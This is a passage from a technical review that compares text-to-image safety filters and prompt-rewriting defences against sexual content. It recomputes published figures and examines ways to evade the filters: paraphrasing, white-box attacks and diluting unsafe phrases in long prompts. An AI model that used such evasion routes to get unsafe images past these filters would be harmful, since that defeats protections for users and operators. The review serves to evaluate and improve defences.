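$$\frac{1}{2}R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; d(e_i, c_0) - R\bigr)$$

over $n$ harmless prompts. The first term favours a small region and the second penalises harmless prompts left outside it. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the share left outside is $\nu R$, so the constant $\nu$ largely determines the false positive rate. Maljkovic and colleagues chose $\nu = 0.0325$ because it gave the best results on a validation set with both harmless and unsafe prompts, which is a second way in which unsafe examples shaped the detector.

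The rule could also flag long prompts by mistake if HySAC places specific descriptions farther out than general ones, because a paragraph of harmless detail could then push a prompt past the radius. This would be the reverse of dilution, in which length causes a detector to miss prompts it should flag.

### Results of the 2026 comparison

Three of the eight sets pair each unsafe prompt with a similar harmless one. ViSU, which *Safe-CLIP* (2023) introduced, supplied 5,000 pairs. MMA has 905 pairs and SneakyPrompt has 182, and each is named after a paper on adversarial prompts. Three other sets contain only harmless or only unsafe prompts. COCO supplied 30,000 harmless captions, I2P\* has 340 unsafe prompts and NSFW56K has 56,000 unsafe prompts. The last two sets, adv-MMA and adv-ViSU, contain adversarial prompts.

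The sets with one kind of prompt give the clearest figures:

| Detector | NSFW56K caught | I2P\* caught | COCO let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| DiffGuard | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Latent Guard | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Detoxify | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| GuardT2I | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.77 |

NSFW-Classifier has the second-highest detection rate on NSFW56K, about 95%, but it also blocks 39% of ordinary captions. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 prompts were unsafe, it would correctly refuse 95 prompts and mistakenly refuse 3,861. The mistaken refusals may be due to its training on Reddit posts, which have little in common with photo captions.

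GuardT2I did worse than guessing, blocking 23% of the harmless COCO captions but only 9% of the explicit ones in NSFW56K. Its design partly explains the low rate on NSFW56K, because it blocks openly explicit prompts only if they contain one of the 25 words after translation. The design does not explain the high rate on COCO, because Yang and colleagues built GuardT2I to reproduce captions like these almost word for word.

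HyPE and DiffGuard performed similarly on NSFW56K and COCO, but on I2P\* HyPE missed a third of the prompts and DiffGuard missed 72%. According to Yang and colleagues, people in online communities wrote the original I2P prompts without explicit keywords, so I2P\* comes closer than NSFW56K to testing implied meaning. But I2P\* combines sexual and violent prompts, and the printed example of a harmful prompt asks for a politician with a gun at a protest. Some of the prompts counted as misses may have doubtful labels.

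For the matched pairs, Maljkovic and colleagues give precision ($P$) and recall but not the false positive rate. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, it follows from the other two:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The next table shows recall and the calculated false positive rate, both in per cent. The false positive rate may be off by a few points because the published figures are rounded.

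| Detector | ViSU | MMA | SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98 / 2 | 92 / 2 | 93 / 44 |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80 / 34 | 96 / 61 | 93 / 46 |
| DiffGuard | 36 / 97 | 88 / 99 | 85 / 100 |
| Latent Guard | 52 / 14 | 81 / 4 | 41 / 4 |
| Detoxify | 26 / 1 | 88 / 4 | 28 / 0 |
| GuardT2I | 77 / 83 | 92 / 67 | 95 / 88 |

HyPE blocked 44% of the harmless prompts in SneakyPrompt, or about 80 of 182. That deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, which describes the result as "without excessive false positives". In the example from this set, the harmless version removes the sex act but keeps a woman in lingerie. Prompts like that are hard to classify because they are suggestive but allowed. Ordinary photo captions like those in COCO don't test this, so HyPE's 1% rate there gives little idea of how it would treat a lingerie shop's prompts. Qi and colleagues, in their tests of SafeGuider,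 found that other external filters also blocked some harmless prompts.

Three results in the DiffGuard row are hard to believe and are not a sound basis for judging DiffGuard. It blocked 1% of COCO captions but apparently blocked at least 97% of the harmless prompts in three other sets, including ViSU, whose harmless prompts are also plain descriptions of scenes. In El Khader and colleagues' own tests, DiffGuard's false positive rate rose to between about 25% and 52%, depending on the test set and the size of the model, when they skipped a clean-up step that removes capitals, numbers and punctuation. Skipping that step might explain some of the false alarms, but not a rate as high as 97%, and it should have affected COCO as well.

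### NSFW56K and the question of length

NSFW56K appears to provide evidence about long prompts because its prompts contain much extra material. Two programs, BLIP and CLIP Interrogator, generated the prompts by describing explicit images collected from the internet. The printed example opens with a ten-word explicit statement, followed by 28 words of tags about style, weather, clothing and mood.

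An explicit phrase is easiest for a CLIP-based detector to find at the start of a prompt, because it falls within the first 20 or so tokens, where CLIP's matching works best, and no encoder will cut it off. The tags also leave its meaning unchanged, whereas the context in a museum description or a cosmetics advertisement would show that the phrase refers to a statue or a colour. If most of the set follows this pattern, a recall of 0.99 shows that HyPE can find an explicit opening followed by tags, but not that it can find an explicit phrase in the middle of a story.

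Maljkovic and colleagues don't report token counts for NSFW56K or recall at different lengths. There are also no shorter versions of the same prompts for comparison, so we can't tell whether the tags lowered any detector's recall. HyPE, like CLIP, accepts at most 77 tokens and would miss anything after that.

The set also lacks harmless prompts in the same style. HyPE flags text that lies outside its region of harmless captions, and a string of tags may lie outside for reasons unrelated to sex. Tests on COCO can't rule this out, because its captions are plain sentences. Running the same two programs on 56,000 harmless images would provide a control. If HyPE also blocked many of those descriptions, its score on NSFW56K would partly reflect the style of the prompts.

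### Checking the printed scores

Maljkovic and colleagues rank the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times P \times \text{recall}}{P + \text{recall}}$$

F1 scores recalculated from the printed precision and recall match nearly every F1 score in the main comparison to within about 0.01. The exception is DiffGuard on adv-ViSU, where a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.40 give 0.57, not the printed 0.65. HyPE has the highest F1 on that set, 0.80, whichever value is used for DiffGuard.

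A second mismatch matters more because it affects the case for using hyperbolic space. To show that the geometry helps, Maljkovic and colleagues built a similar detector, CLIP-SVDD, from ordinary CLIP embeddings and flat distances. They report a precision of 0.08, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.66 on ViSU, but that precision and recall give an F1 of 0.15.

The precision is almost certainly the misprint. ViSU has as many harmless prompts as unsafe ones, so a detector that catches 96% of the unsafe prompts would have a precision of 0.49 even if it blocked every harmless prompt. The printed F1 fits a precision of about 0.50, so CLIP-SVDD flagged nearly everything. The baseline was useless on either reading, and HyPE's 0.98 is far better.

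The comparison still does not isolate the effect of the geometry, because HySAC was trained on matched safe and unsafe examples and the CLIP encoder was not. A flat encoder trained to push unsafe prompts outwards would be a fairer baseline, and it might do as well as HySAC.

*GuardT2I* has similar mistakes. The text gives 98.4% as GuardT2I's average AUROC over six sets of adversarial prompts, but that is the figure for one set; the average is 96.8%. The AUROC values for Detoxify and NSFW-Classifier also look swapped in places. On one set, Detoxify could catch 95% of the unsafe prompts while blocking 13.7% of the harmless ones, so its AUROC must be at least $0.95 \times 0.863$, or 82%, but the printed value is 79.3%.

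### Why the developers' own results look better

Yang and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.9% for GuardT2I on adversarial prompts from MMA, but it caught only 10% of the adv-MMA prompts in the 2026 comparison. El Khader and colleagues report an F1 of 0.96 for the largest DiffGuard on prompts based on SneakyPrompt, compared with 0.60 in the later test. Latent Guard had an AUROC of 90.8% to 98.5% in the six main tests that Liu and colleagues ran on their own data, but caught only about half of the unsafe prompts in ViSU and NSFW56K.

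Part of the gap comes from thresholds. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks prompts, but a detector that ranks them well can still misclassify many if its threshold is poorly chosen. In Liu and colleagues' test on unsafe captions containing a listed concept, Latent Guard's AUROC was 98.5%, but it classified only 86.8% of the prompts correctly with the single threshold they used for all tests on their own data. They chose a separate threshold for each of two outside data sets, and Latent Guard still classified only 79.4% and 70.1% of the prompts correctly. A company that installs the filter could not tune the threshold this way without labelled examples of its users' prompts.

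A changed threshold might also explain GuardT2I's results in the 2026 comparison. On MMA it caught 92% of the unsafe prompts and blocked about 67% of the harmless ones, but on adv-MMA it caught 10% and blocked almost no harmless prompts. If the harmless prompts were the same or similar, the detector must have run with different settings on the two sets.

Each detector has an advantage on prompts that resemble its training data. Maljkovic and colleagues fitted HyPE's radius on harmless prompts from ViSU and chose $\nu$ on ViSU's validation set, and HyPE unsurprisingly scored best on ViSU. The HySAC encoder's training also suits ViSU's format of matched images and captions. Latent Guard also depends on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the list at random, accuracy on one outside data set fell from 79.4% to 60.0%, so retesting Latent Guard with another list in effect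 tests a different filter.

The test sets also differ, even where they share a name. Yang and colleagues used the disguised prompts that the MMA and SneakyPrompt attacks produced. The 2026 sets called MMA and SneakyPrompt contain openly harmful prompts, and the disguised ones are in adv-MMA and adv-ViSU. This puts GuardT2I at a disadvantage on the openly harmful sets, because its similarity check responds to disguise. adv-MMA also differs from the MMA test that Yang and colleagues ran, because Maljkovic and colleagues aimed the attack at HySAC. The CLIP embedding that GuardT2I translates may therefore contain much less of a prompt's hidden meaning.

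Results also seem to depend on who runs the comparison. Each of these papers ranks its own detector first or close to first, and Wang and colleagues, who developed AEIOU, also found low recall for Latent Guard and GuardT2I. Researchers know how to set up their own detector and have less reason to tune a competitor's. The ranking in any one of these papers is therefore weaker evidence than a result that recurs across several. For example, both Latent Guard's developers and their competitors found that it loses accuracy on prompts unlike its training captions.

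These tests don't establish how the detectors perform on long prompts, because the prompts in the older papers are mostly short too. In one of El Khader and colleagues' test sets, the prompts from each source averaged between 8 and 17 words.

### Stress tests of HyPE

Maljkovic and colleagues also tested HyPE on prompts that differ from its training data or were altered to evade it. The mildest change was machine translation of ViSU into Spanish, French and Italian, which lowered HyPE's recall from 98% to between 84% and 90%, still a good result. But judging by the precision figures, false alarms rose from 2% to between 24% and 33%. One would expect this of a detector that flags unfamiliar text, and it makes the missing test on harmless prompts full of style tags more important.

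HyPE caught 93% of the adversarial prompts in adv-MMA and 67% of those in adv-ViSU. Its F1 was the highest on both sets.

Paraphrased prompts were harder to detect. Maljkovic and colleagues used software that rewrites a prompt in other words, guided by the responses of the detector under attack. On ViSU, HyPE's recall fell to 67% with moderate rewriting and 58% with heavier rewriting. On NSFW56K, 27% of prompts got past it with moderate rewriting and 32% with heavier rewriting, although it had caught 99% of the originals. The other detectors did worse. NSFW-Classifier missed more than 80% of the NSFW56K prompts, and DiffGuard, Detoxify and Latent Guard caught none of the ViSU prompts. The test did not include GuardT2I.

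These results are more relevant to indirect prompts than results for adversarial prompts, many of which are garbled text, because paraphrasing is meant to preserve a prompt's meaning. However, they only count how many prompts got past the detector, and some of the rewritten prompts may no longer have produced an unsafe image.

In the hardest test, the attacker had full access to HyPE, including its encoder and radius. The attacker altered 1,000 prompts, trading off how well they kept their harmful meaning against how well they stayed inside HyPE's safe region. HyPE caught 99% of the prompts when evasion was given no weight, 80% and then 35% as that weight increased, and 12% at the maximum weight.

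Maljkovic and colleagues reply that prompts lose their harmful content when they evade HyPE. They support this with sample prompts and images, which become less harmful as the weight on evasion increases. The argument is plausible, since the attack explicitly trades harmfulness against evasion. But they do not report how many of the prompts that got past HyPE still produced unsafe images. That figure would matter most at the intermediate settings, where recall has already fallen to 35%. The attack also ran for only ten rounds, and an attacker who ran more might find a better trade-off.

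Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off between evasion and harmful content for GuardT2I. As their attacker put more weight on evasion, the share of prompts that got past the detector rose from 33% to 71%, while the share of those that produced an unsafe image, according to Stable Diffusion's image checker, fell from 36% to 13%. The full attack succeeded on at most 16% of 100 prompts, or 24% when they doubled its running time. Attackers who evaded GuardT2I therefore lost much of the harmful content, though not all of it, and something similar may hold for HyPE.

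The last test used a concept combination attack, in which the attacker adds explicit content directly to the vectors of a harmless prompt. Without HyPE, the attack greatly increased the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found in the resulting images, but with HyPE in place, NudeNet found none. The attack requires access to the inside of the generator, and the explicit content it adds gives a strong signal to a detector that examines the embedding. Despite the similar name, a compositional prompt contains no explicit part, so HyPE could block every concept combination attack and still miss a compositional prompt.

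## Tests of defences that rewrite the prompt or its embedding

Defences that rewrite the prompt or its embedding return a picture instead of refusing the request, so researchers count unsafe images rather than unsafe prompts that the defence missed. Some report an unsafe ratio, the share of images that a classifier labels unsafe. Others count the exposed body parts that NudeNet detects and report how far the defence lowers that count. One picture can contain several detections, so removing 90% of the detections does not necessarily make 90% of the pictures safe.

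### Removing or replacing words

HyPS is the second half of the system that Maljkovic and colleagues built around HyPE, and it starts when HyPE flags a prompt. It uses a method called integrated gradients to find the words that caused the alarm. The method moves the prompt's token vectors gradually from a neutral starting point $x'$ to their real values $x$ and adds up how strongly the detector's score $F$ responds to each token along the way:

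$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The contributions $a_i$ add up to the total change in the score, so each $a_i$ is one token's share of that change. If the tokenizer has split a word into pieces, HyPS adds the pieces' contributions together.

It then changes the words with the largest shares, and Maljkovic and colleagues tried three ways to do this. The simplest deletes the words. Another replaces each word with the thesaurus antonym that CLIP rates most similar to it, or deletes the word if it has no antonym. The most elaborate uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to find a safe replacement when the thesaurus has none. Replacement keeps more of the sentence than deletion, but an antonym may not make sense in context. For example, if HyPE mistakenly flagged "nude lipstick", the thesaurus method might change it to "clothed lipstick".

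Only a separate check of the generated images can show that HyPS's rewriting worked, because a prompt can pass HyPE and still produce nudity. Counting the rewritten prompts that HyPE accepts would be close to circular, since HyPS chooses words by their effect on HyPE's score.

SafeGuider also removes words, but it chooses them by trial and error. Qi and colleagues trained its recogniser on end-marker vectors from 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 adversarial prompts. If a prompt's safety score is 0.5 or lower, SafeGuider deletes each token in turn and records how the score changes. It then ranks the tokens by this effect and tries deleting combinations of them, keeping the six most promising versions at each step. The goal is a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-marker vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's.

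The recogniser rarely flags harmless prompts. It flagged three of 2,000 COCO captions (0.15%) and 0.70% of captions from Conceptual Captions, a collection of image descriptions from the web. NSFW-Classifier blocked 35% of the same COCO captions, close to the 39% that Maljkovic and colleagues found. The result on web captions is especially interesting because some of them contain sensitive words, such as a description of bridesmaid dresses in nude tones, but Qi and colleagues don't report how many. The 0.70% may also include captions from the training data, because they describe the test captions as a held-out fifth of their collection but label the set as 9,000 captions, which is nearly all of it.

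SafeGuider's results on unsafe prompts depend on the measure used. Its recogniser missed 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P. Qi and colleagues call this an attack success rate and compare it with the rates for concept erasure, although those rates count prompts that produced nudity. In the generated images, NudeNet detected 83% less nudity with SafeGuider than without a defence. Across six sets of prompts, the reduction ranged from 82% to 93%.

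About 17% of the nudity remained on I2P, although SafeGuider's recogniser missed only about 5% of the prompts. Unless the missed prompts produced far more nudity than the others, most of what remained came from prompts that SafeGuider had recognised and rewritten. Refusing those prompts would have been safer, but rewriting them still returns a picture, which may justify the added risk for users who worded a request carelessly. The search also took about 12 seconds per prompt on average, in a set-up where generating the images took 65 seconds.

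POSI, an earlier defence, rewrites unsafe prompts into safe ones using a trained language model rather than a search. It did poorly in two studies by developers of competing defences, leaving 45% of images unsafe in one and removing only 23% of the detections in the other. The result is more credible because the two studies agree, though neither team had a reason to make POSI perform as well as it could.

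### Adding learned vectors to the prompt

*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standing instruction that chatbot operators put before every conversation. An image generator has no separate place for such an instruction, so PromptGuard adds a new "word" to the text encoder's vocabulary. The word is a vector with no spelling that a user could type, and training adjusts the vector until its presence makes pictures safe.

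To train it, Yuan and colleagues collected 789 unsafe prompts, generated an image for each and used editing software to make a safe version, for example by dressing the people. The image model learns by predicting the noise in a noisy picture. PromptGuard leaves the model alone and adjusts the new vector so that the model predicts well for the safe version and badly for the unsafe one. In outline, it minimises

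$$(1-\lambda)\,E_{\text{safe}} - \lambda\,E_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where each $E$ is a prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Training also includes 200 harmless prompts with their pictures, so that the vector does not spoil them. There is one vector each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, and PromptGuard appends all four to every prompt.

The unsafe ratio of 5.84% in the paper's abstract is the average for these four categories, and political images raise it. For sexual prompts alone, PromptGuard lowered the ratio on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 71.2% to 1.5%. The lowered ratio was 3.8% when measured with a different classifier, LlavaGuard. The average CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 26.52 to 25.96, and the vectors added almost no running time.

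Vectors trained on other categories also help reduce sexual content. A vector trained only on sexual images left 12% of pictures unsafe, and one trained only on violence still reduced the unsafe ratio in the sexual category to 21.5%. The training seems rather unstable, though. When Yuan and colleagues increased $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.5 and then 0.6, the unsafe ratio for the sexual vector went from 12% to 30.5% and then to 9%. No obvious property of the method explains that jump, so chance in the training may strongly affect how well a given vector works.

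PromptGuard was also much weaker on generators with different text encoders. The existing vectors transferred well to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has the same encoder as Stable Diffusion 1.4. On Stable Diffusion XL, which adds a second encoder, vectors trained for that model reduced the unsafe ratio only from 51% to 23.5% at the best setting. On DeepFloyd IF, which uses T5, the ratio fell from 45% to 21.5%. These tests used only the vector for sexual content, so the fair comparison is with the 12% or less on Stable Diffusion 1.4, not the 1.5% reached with all four vectors.

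An always-on defence affects harmless prompts too. Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, added a gate to reduce this cost. They also did without training images. GPT-4o rewrote unsafe prompts into similar safe ones, and 572 pairs passed a check for similarity and safety. Training then compares three noise predictions from the image model: $\epsilon^m$ for the unsafe prompt, $\epsilon^s$ for its safe rewrite, and $\tilde{\epsilon}^m$ for the unsafe prompt with the learned vector in front. It minimises

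$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert\tilde{\epsilon}^m - \epsilon^s\rVert^2 - \lVert\tilde{\epsilon}^m - \epsilon^m\rVert^2 + M\bigr)$$

This term becomes zero once the vector has moved the prediction closer to the safe rewrite than to the original by at least the margin $M$. Another term keeps the vector from changing what the safe rewrites produce.

The gate is a small network that gives each prompt a toxicity score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. PromptSafe multiplies the learned vector $v^*$ by that score before adding it, so $v' = \gamma v^*$. Harmless prompts score 0.07 on average, and a prompt with that score gets 7% of the vector. The gate misclassified 7% of harmless prompts, but a misclassified prompt results in a somewhat altered picture rather than a refusal.

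Jing and colleagues compared PromptSafe with PromptGuard and SafeGuider on Stable Diffusion 1.4. LPIPS in the table measures how different a picture looks from a reference photograph, so lower is better.

| Defence | Unsafe images, sexual prompts | CLIP score, harmless prompts | LPIPS, harmless prompts | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64% | 26.56 | 0.695 | 0.58 |
| SafeGuider | 11.44% | 26.27 | 0.696 | 6.25 |
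| PromptGuard | 1.99% | 25.75 | 0.710 | 0.59 |
| PromptSafe | 1.99% | 26.30 | 0.694 | 0.58 |

All the percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a test of 201 images. If so, 1.99% is four images, which is so few that the true rate for either defence could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The gap between these two defences and SafeGuider, which had 23 images, is too large to be chance. SafeGuider reduced the rate by 84%, from 72.64% to 11.44%, which agrees with Qi and colleagues' own measurement.

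PromptSafe's advantage on harmless prompts is less certain. Jing and colleagues give COCO 2017 validation captions as an example of the harmless text that trained the gate, and they took their harmless test prompts from the same validation set. The gate may therefore have recognised these captions more easily than other text. PromptSafe lowered the CLIP score by 0.65 on COCO 2014 and by 0.44 on another collection, compared with 0.26 in the table. It still did better than PromptGuard on both collections.

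Jing and colleagues also show that the strength of such a defence depends heavily on the weight it gives to safety. With a low weight, 66.5% of pictures for sexual prompts were unsafe and the CLIP score was 26.33. With a high weight, only 1% were unsafe, but the score fell to 20.34, which means that pictures for harmless prompts often no longer matched the text. Judging the method therefore requires both the unsafe ratio and the effect on harmless images, because both change with this setting.

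### Subtracting nudity from the embedding

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, placed a separate network between the text encoder and the image model. Their embedding sanitiser receives the vector $e_i$ at each position $i$ of the prompt. One part, a six-layer transformer, estimates the unsafe component $h_i$ of each vector. A smaller part gives that component a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1, and the sanitiser subtracts the product:

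$$e_i' = e_i - \alpha\, s_i\, h_i$$

The operator can adjust $\alpha$ after training. Qiu and colleagues set it to 3 and suggest raising it for users who repeatedly break the rules.

The scores show which positions the sanitiser treats as unsafe. In a short phrase about a nude person, "nude" scored 0.99 and "person" 0.62. The second score makes sense because CLIP's attention has mixed "nude" into the vector at "person". A defence that cleaned only the explicit word would leave this trace. Scores also depend on context. "Suit" scored 0.05 in "formal suit" but 0.64 in an idiom that means nakedness. These are a few chosen examples, so they show only that the sanitiser can use context.

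To train the sanitiser, Qiu and colleagues filled prompts with random tokens, up to CLIP's limit of 77, and inserted target words such as "nude" at random positions. They made a safe copy of each prompt by replacing "nude" with "dressed", then trained the sanitiser to give both versions the same embedding. But random text can also contain other words for nudity, which would remain in the safe copy and train the sanitiser to preserve them. To avoid this, they sanitise both copies before comparing them, which raised average erasure on three sets of adversarial prompts from 79% to 92%.

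A sanitiser could satisfy this objective perfectly by turning every prompt into the same embedding. A second term prevents this by keeping the embeddings of COCO captions close to the originals. Without that term, the CLIP score fell from 31.00 to 27.07.

The next table shows results from Qiu and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A negative prompt lists concepts that the generator steers away from, and ESD is a form of concept erasure.

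| Defence | Detections removed, I2P sexual prompts | Average over three adversarial sets | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 31.31 | 25.15 |
| POSI | 22.6% | 39.5% | 30.08 | 25.71 |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.2% | 53.7% | 30.84 | 26.49 |
| Negative prompt | 49.0% | 30.6% | 30.24 | 30.63 |
| ESD | 72.7% | 59.5% | 29.25 | 24.38 |
| Embedding sanitiser | 90.2% | 91.7% | 31.00 | 24.56 |

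The sanitiser's average erasure of 91.73% comes from the middle column, which covers adversarial prompts, not ordinary requests. Erasure on the three sets behind that average ranges from 85% to 99%. Many of those prompts contain garbled text that resembles the random strings in the sanitiser's training data. This similarity may explain why Qiu and colleagues got worse results, an average of 64%, when they trained on 50,000 natural sentences, though the random training set was also about six times as large. They conclude that coherent training text brings no benefit. That may be true for adversarial prompts, but the experiment doesn't show whether it holds for ordinary ones.

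SAFREE subtracts something too, but it needs no training. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, describe it as a filter based on distances between masked embeddings and unsafe concepts. Masking hides part of the prompt. If the embedding moves away from the unsafe concepts when a particular word is hidden, that word was contributing to the unsafe meaning. SAFREE then removes the unsafe direction from the embedding. In the simplest case, with one unsafe direction $\hat{n}$ of length 1, this is a projection:

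$$v' = v - (v\cdot\hat{n})\,\hat{n}$$

The result is at right angles to $\hat{n}$, and a vector with no component along $\hat{n}$ is unchanged. However, the vector for "nude lipstick" would lose any part that the colour shares with nakedness.

### Retraining the text encoder

Home users can leave out a separate sanitiser, so Qiu and colleagues also trained the text encoder to produce sanitised embeddings. This lowered average erasure on adversarial prompts from 92% to 81%. Other defences start from the encoder. Safe-CLIP, for example, retrains CLIP on pairs of texts and images to break the links between unsafe words and unsafe pictures. Like concept erasure, this changes weights, but in the text encoder rather than the image model.

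Ahn and Jung's method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), moves unsafe prompts much farther. It takes the vector $u_i$ of each unsafe training prompt and finds the safe prompt whose vector $s_i^*$ has the lowest cosine similarity to it. It then pushes that vector away from the direction of the word "nudity", whose vector is $n$, to obtain a target:

$$t_i = s_i^* - \beta\,\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

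The push is necessary because even the selected safe vectors had some similarity to $n$. Training adjusts the encoder so that each unsafe prompt points towards its target, safe prompts stay near their original vectors, and "nudity" points in the same direction as an empty prompt. The process takes 90 seconds and does not increase the time needed to generate each image.

By design, DES holds safe prompts less firmly in place if they were already close to "nudity", which Ahn and Jung describe as a moderate adjustment of ambiguous prompts. This probably affects prompts for nude lipstick or a classical statue more than prompts for a kitchen or a dog. DES also moves an unsafe prompt towards the safe prompt least like it, so the picture may lose the beach or the museum along with the nudity. CLIP scores on harmless captions would not reveal either effect.

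Ahn and Jung tested several defences on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts from I2P. Their NudeNet totals include detections of feet, bellies and armpits, which the second column below leaves out.

| Defence | All detections | Breasts, genitals and buttocks | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 851 | 369 | 16.57 | 26.46 |
| Safe-CLIP | 404 | 154 | 17.49 | 25.73 |
| SAFREE | 263 | 99 | 27.09 | 25.82 |
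| ESD | 105 | 28 | 17.75 | 25.30 |
| DES | 16 | 1 | 15.44 | 25.52 |

More than half of the original detections were feet, bellies or armpits. Removing them doesn't change how the defences rank, and it makes DES look even better. SAFREE kept harmless pictures close to their captions but made them look much less like real photographs, judging by its FID. DES was less effective on FLUX.1, a newer generator whose text encoders Ahn and Jung had to retrain separately. They report an attack success rate of 9.47% on FLUX.1, compared with 0.52% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

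### Why the figures cannot be ranked against each other

The results reported in the defences' abstracts measure different things, so they can't all be ranked together. Yuan and colleagues report an unsafe ratio of 5.84% for PromptGuard, Jing and colleagues 2.36% for PromptSafe, and Qi and colleagues a maximum attack success rate of 5.48% for SafeGuider. The first two are shares of unsafe images averaged over four kinds of content, which hides the tie between PromptGuard and PromptSafe on sexual prompts in Jing and colleagues' test. SafeGuider's 5.48% is the share of prompts that its recogniser missed, and its false positive rates of 0.15% and 0.70% concern only harmless prompts. The sanitiser's 91.73% is a reduction in detections on adversarial prompts, so higher is better.

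The same defence gets different results in different studies, so converting everything to the same unit would not solve the problem. Safe-CLIP removed 33% of detections on sexual prompts from I2P in Qiu and colleagues' test and 53% on I2P prompts in Ahn and Jung's. ESD removed 73% in Qiu and colleagues' test, 88% in Ahn and Jung's and 81% in Qi and colleagues'. These gaps are as large as many of the improvements that the papers report.

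Several choices could account for these differences. Qiu and colleagues set NudeNet's confidence threshold to zero, so even its most doubtful detections count. The studies use different versions of Stable Diffusion and possibly different I2P prompts. Results also vary with the classifier. In Yuan and colleagues' test, UCE, another form of concept erasure, left 1.8% of sexual images unsafe according to one classifier and 11.3% according to LlavaGuard. Jing and colleagues say they used the same benchmark as Yuan and colleagues, but they report 13.9% for UCE.

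The damage to harmless images is no easier to compare across papers. Undefended Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a CLIP score on COCO captions of 26.5 in Yuan and colleagues' test, 28.4 in Qi and colleagues' and 31.3 in Qiu and colleagues', so a defence that scores 27 could look harmless in one paper and destructive in another. Differences within a study are more informative, although the developers always gave their own method particular attention.

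### What each defence needs in a long prompt

The next section describes tests of SAFREE and negative prompts on long prompts. Qi, Yuan, Jing and their colleagues report no results by prompt length, so what follows about the defences above is inferred from how those defences work.

HyPS and SafeGuider have to do the most, because they must recognise the prompt as unsafe and then find words whose removal makes it safe. In the toy model of dilution, deleting the unsafe token lowers the cosine by 0.5 in a 4-token prompt but by only 0.11 in a 77-token one, so in a long prompt the unsafe word is harder to distinguish from words that shift the score by accident. A long prompt may also mention nudity more than once. Deleting one mention might then barely change the safety score, and the ranking that guides SafeGuider's search would miss them all. The search also tries combinations of deletions,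 but its depth of 25 probably limits it to deleting 25 tokens.

Qi and colleagues have some evidence that the end marker's attention concentrates on important words. In ordinary captions, these words received 81.3% of its attention in the first six layers and 82.1% in the last six. But that is an increase of only 0.8 percentage points, and a long description has many important words that have nothing to do with nudity. HyPS could also alter harmless prompts. If a long harmless description fell outside HyPE's radius because of its detail, the attribution would be spread over many harmless words, and HyPS would start to delete or replace them.

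PromptSafe doesn't rely on matching specific words, but its gate does need a detectable signal. If descriptions of scenery dilute that signal and $\gamma$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the prompt gets half of the protective vector. If half of the vector still has some effect, this gradual loss of protection is better than the sudden failure of a detector when its score falls below a threshold.

PromptGuard adds the same four vectors to the end of every prompt, so it doesn't depend on detecting a word or signal. An encoder that cuts off overlong prompts would remove these vectors first, unless the software reserves space for them. A long prompt could weaken their effect even if it fits. Each position in CLIP draws only on earlier ones, so vectors at the end can't change the vectors of the user's own words. They can act only through their own positions, the end marker and the padding after it. A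 10-token prompt leaves 61 positions of padding, while a 70-token prompt leaves one. PromptSafe avoids this problem by putting its vectors in front of the prompt.

The embedding sanitiser checks each position for an unsafe component, so harmless scenery does not automatically dilute the signal as it does in an average. It is the only one of these defences whose developers deliberately trained it on unsafe prompts of every length up to 77 tokens. However, the training used strings of random tokens, which are a poor model of a story, where the surrounding sentences affect what a word means. The harmless training text was short COCO captions, so the sanitiser may degrade results for long harmless prompts more than the CLIP scores suggest.

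A retrained encoder has no separate step for detecting unsafe words or flagging prompts, so it must have learned to treat long unsafe prompts as unsafe. The DES encoder had little opportunity to learn this because its training prompts come from the collection that Liu and colleagues wrote for Latent Guard, whose captions have at most 20 words. A long prompt with one explicit phrase may have an embedding close to those of harmless scenes, and DES trains the encoder to leave such embeddings unchanged.

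## Tests with long, detailed prompts

The direct way to measure the effect of prompt length is to write a short and a long version of the same request and run a defence on both. None of the studies described so far did this. The most relevant results come from tests of video generators, which usually work from long prompts. These results are indirect evidence, because the long and short prompts in those tests ask for different scenes.

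### How short requests become long prompts

Few people write a hundred-word prompt for a short clip, but leading video generators by default work from prompts that a language model has expanded with extra detail, as *T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper mentions that CogVideoX's developers give a general language model a few example prompts to imitate, while HunyuanVideo's developers offer a separate rewriting model. FLUX.2's optional caption upsampling does something similar for images.

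A service that uses a language model to expand prompts has to decide which version to screen. If it screens only the user's words, it misses anything the model adds, such as nudity when the user asked only for a goddess in a Roman bath. If it screens only the expanded version, a paragraph of scenery may dilute an explicit phrase or push it past the detector's token limit. Screening both versions addresses both problems but adds false alarms.

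Expanding prompts with a language model can also make filtering easier. The model might rewrite "nude lipstick" as "lipstick in a soft beige shade", which a keyword filter would let through. It might also tone down an explicit request or refuse to elaborate on it. Ye and colleagues wrote their test prompts with an "uncensored" version of the language model Llama 3. A service that expands prompts with an ordinary language model might never pass such prompts to its image generator.

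### Detailed prompts on three video generators

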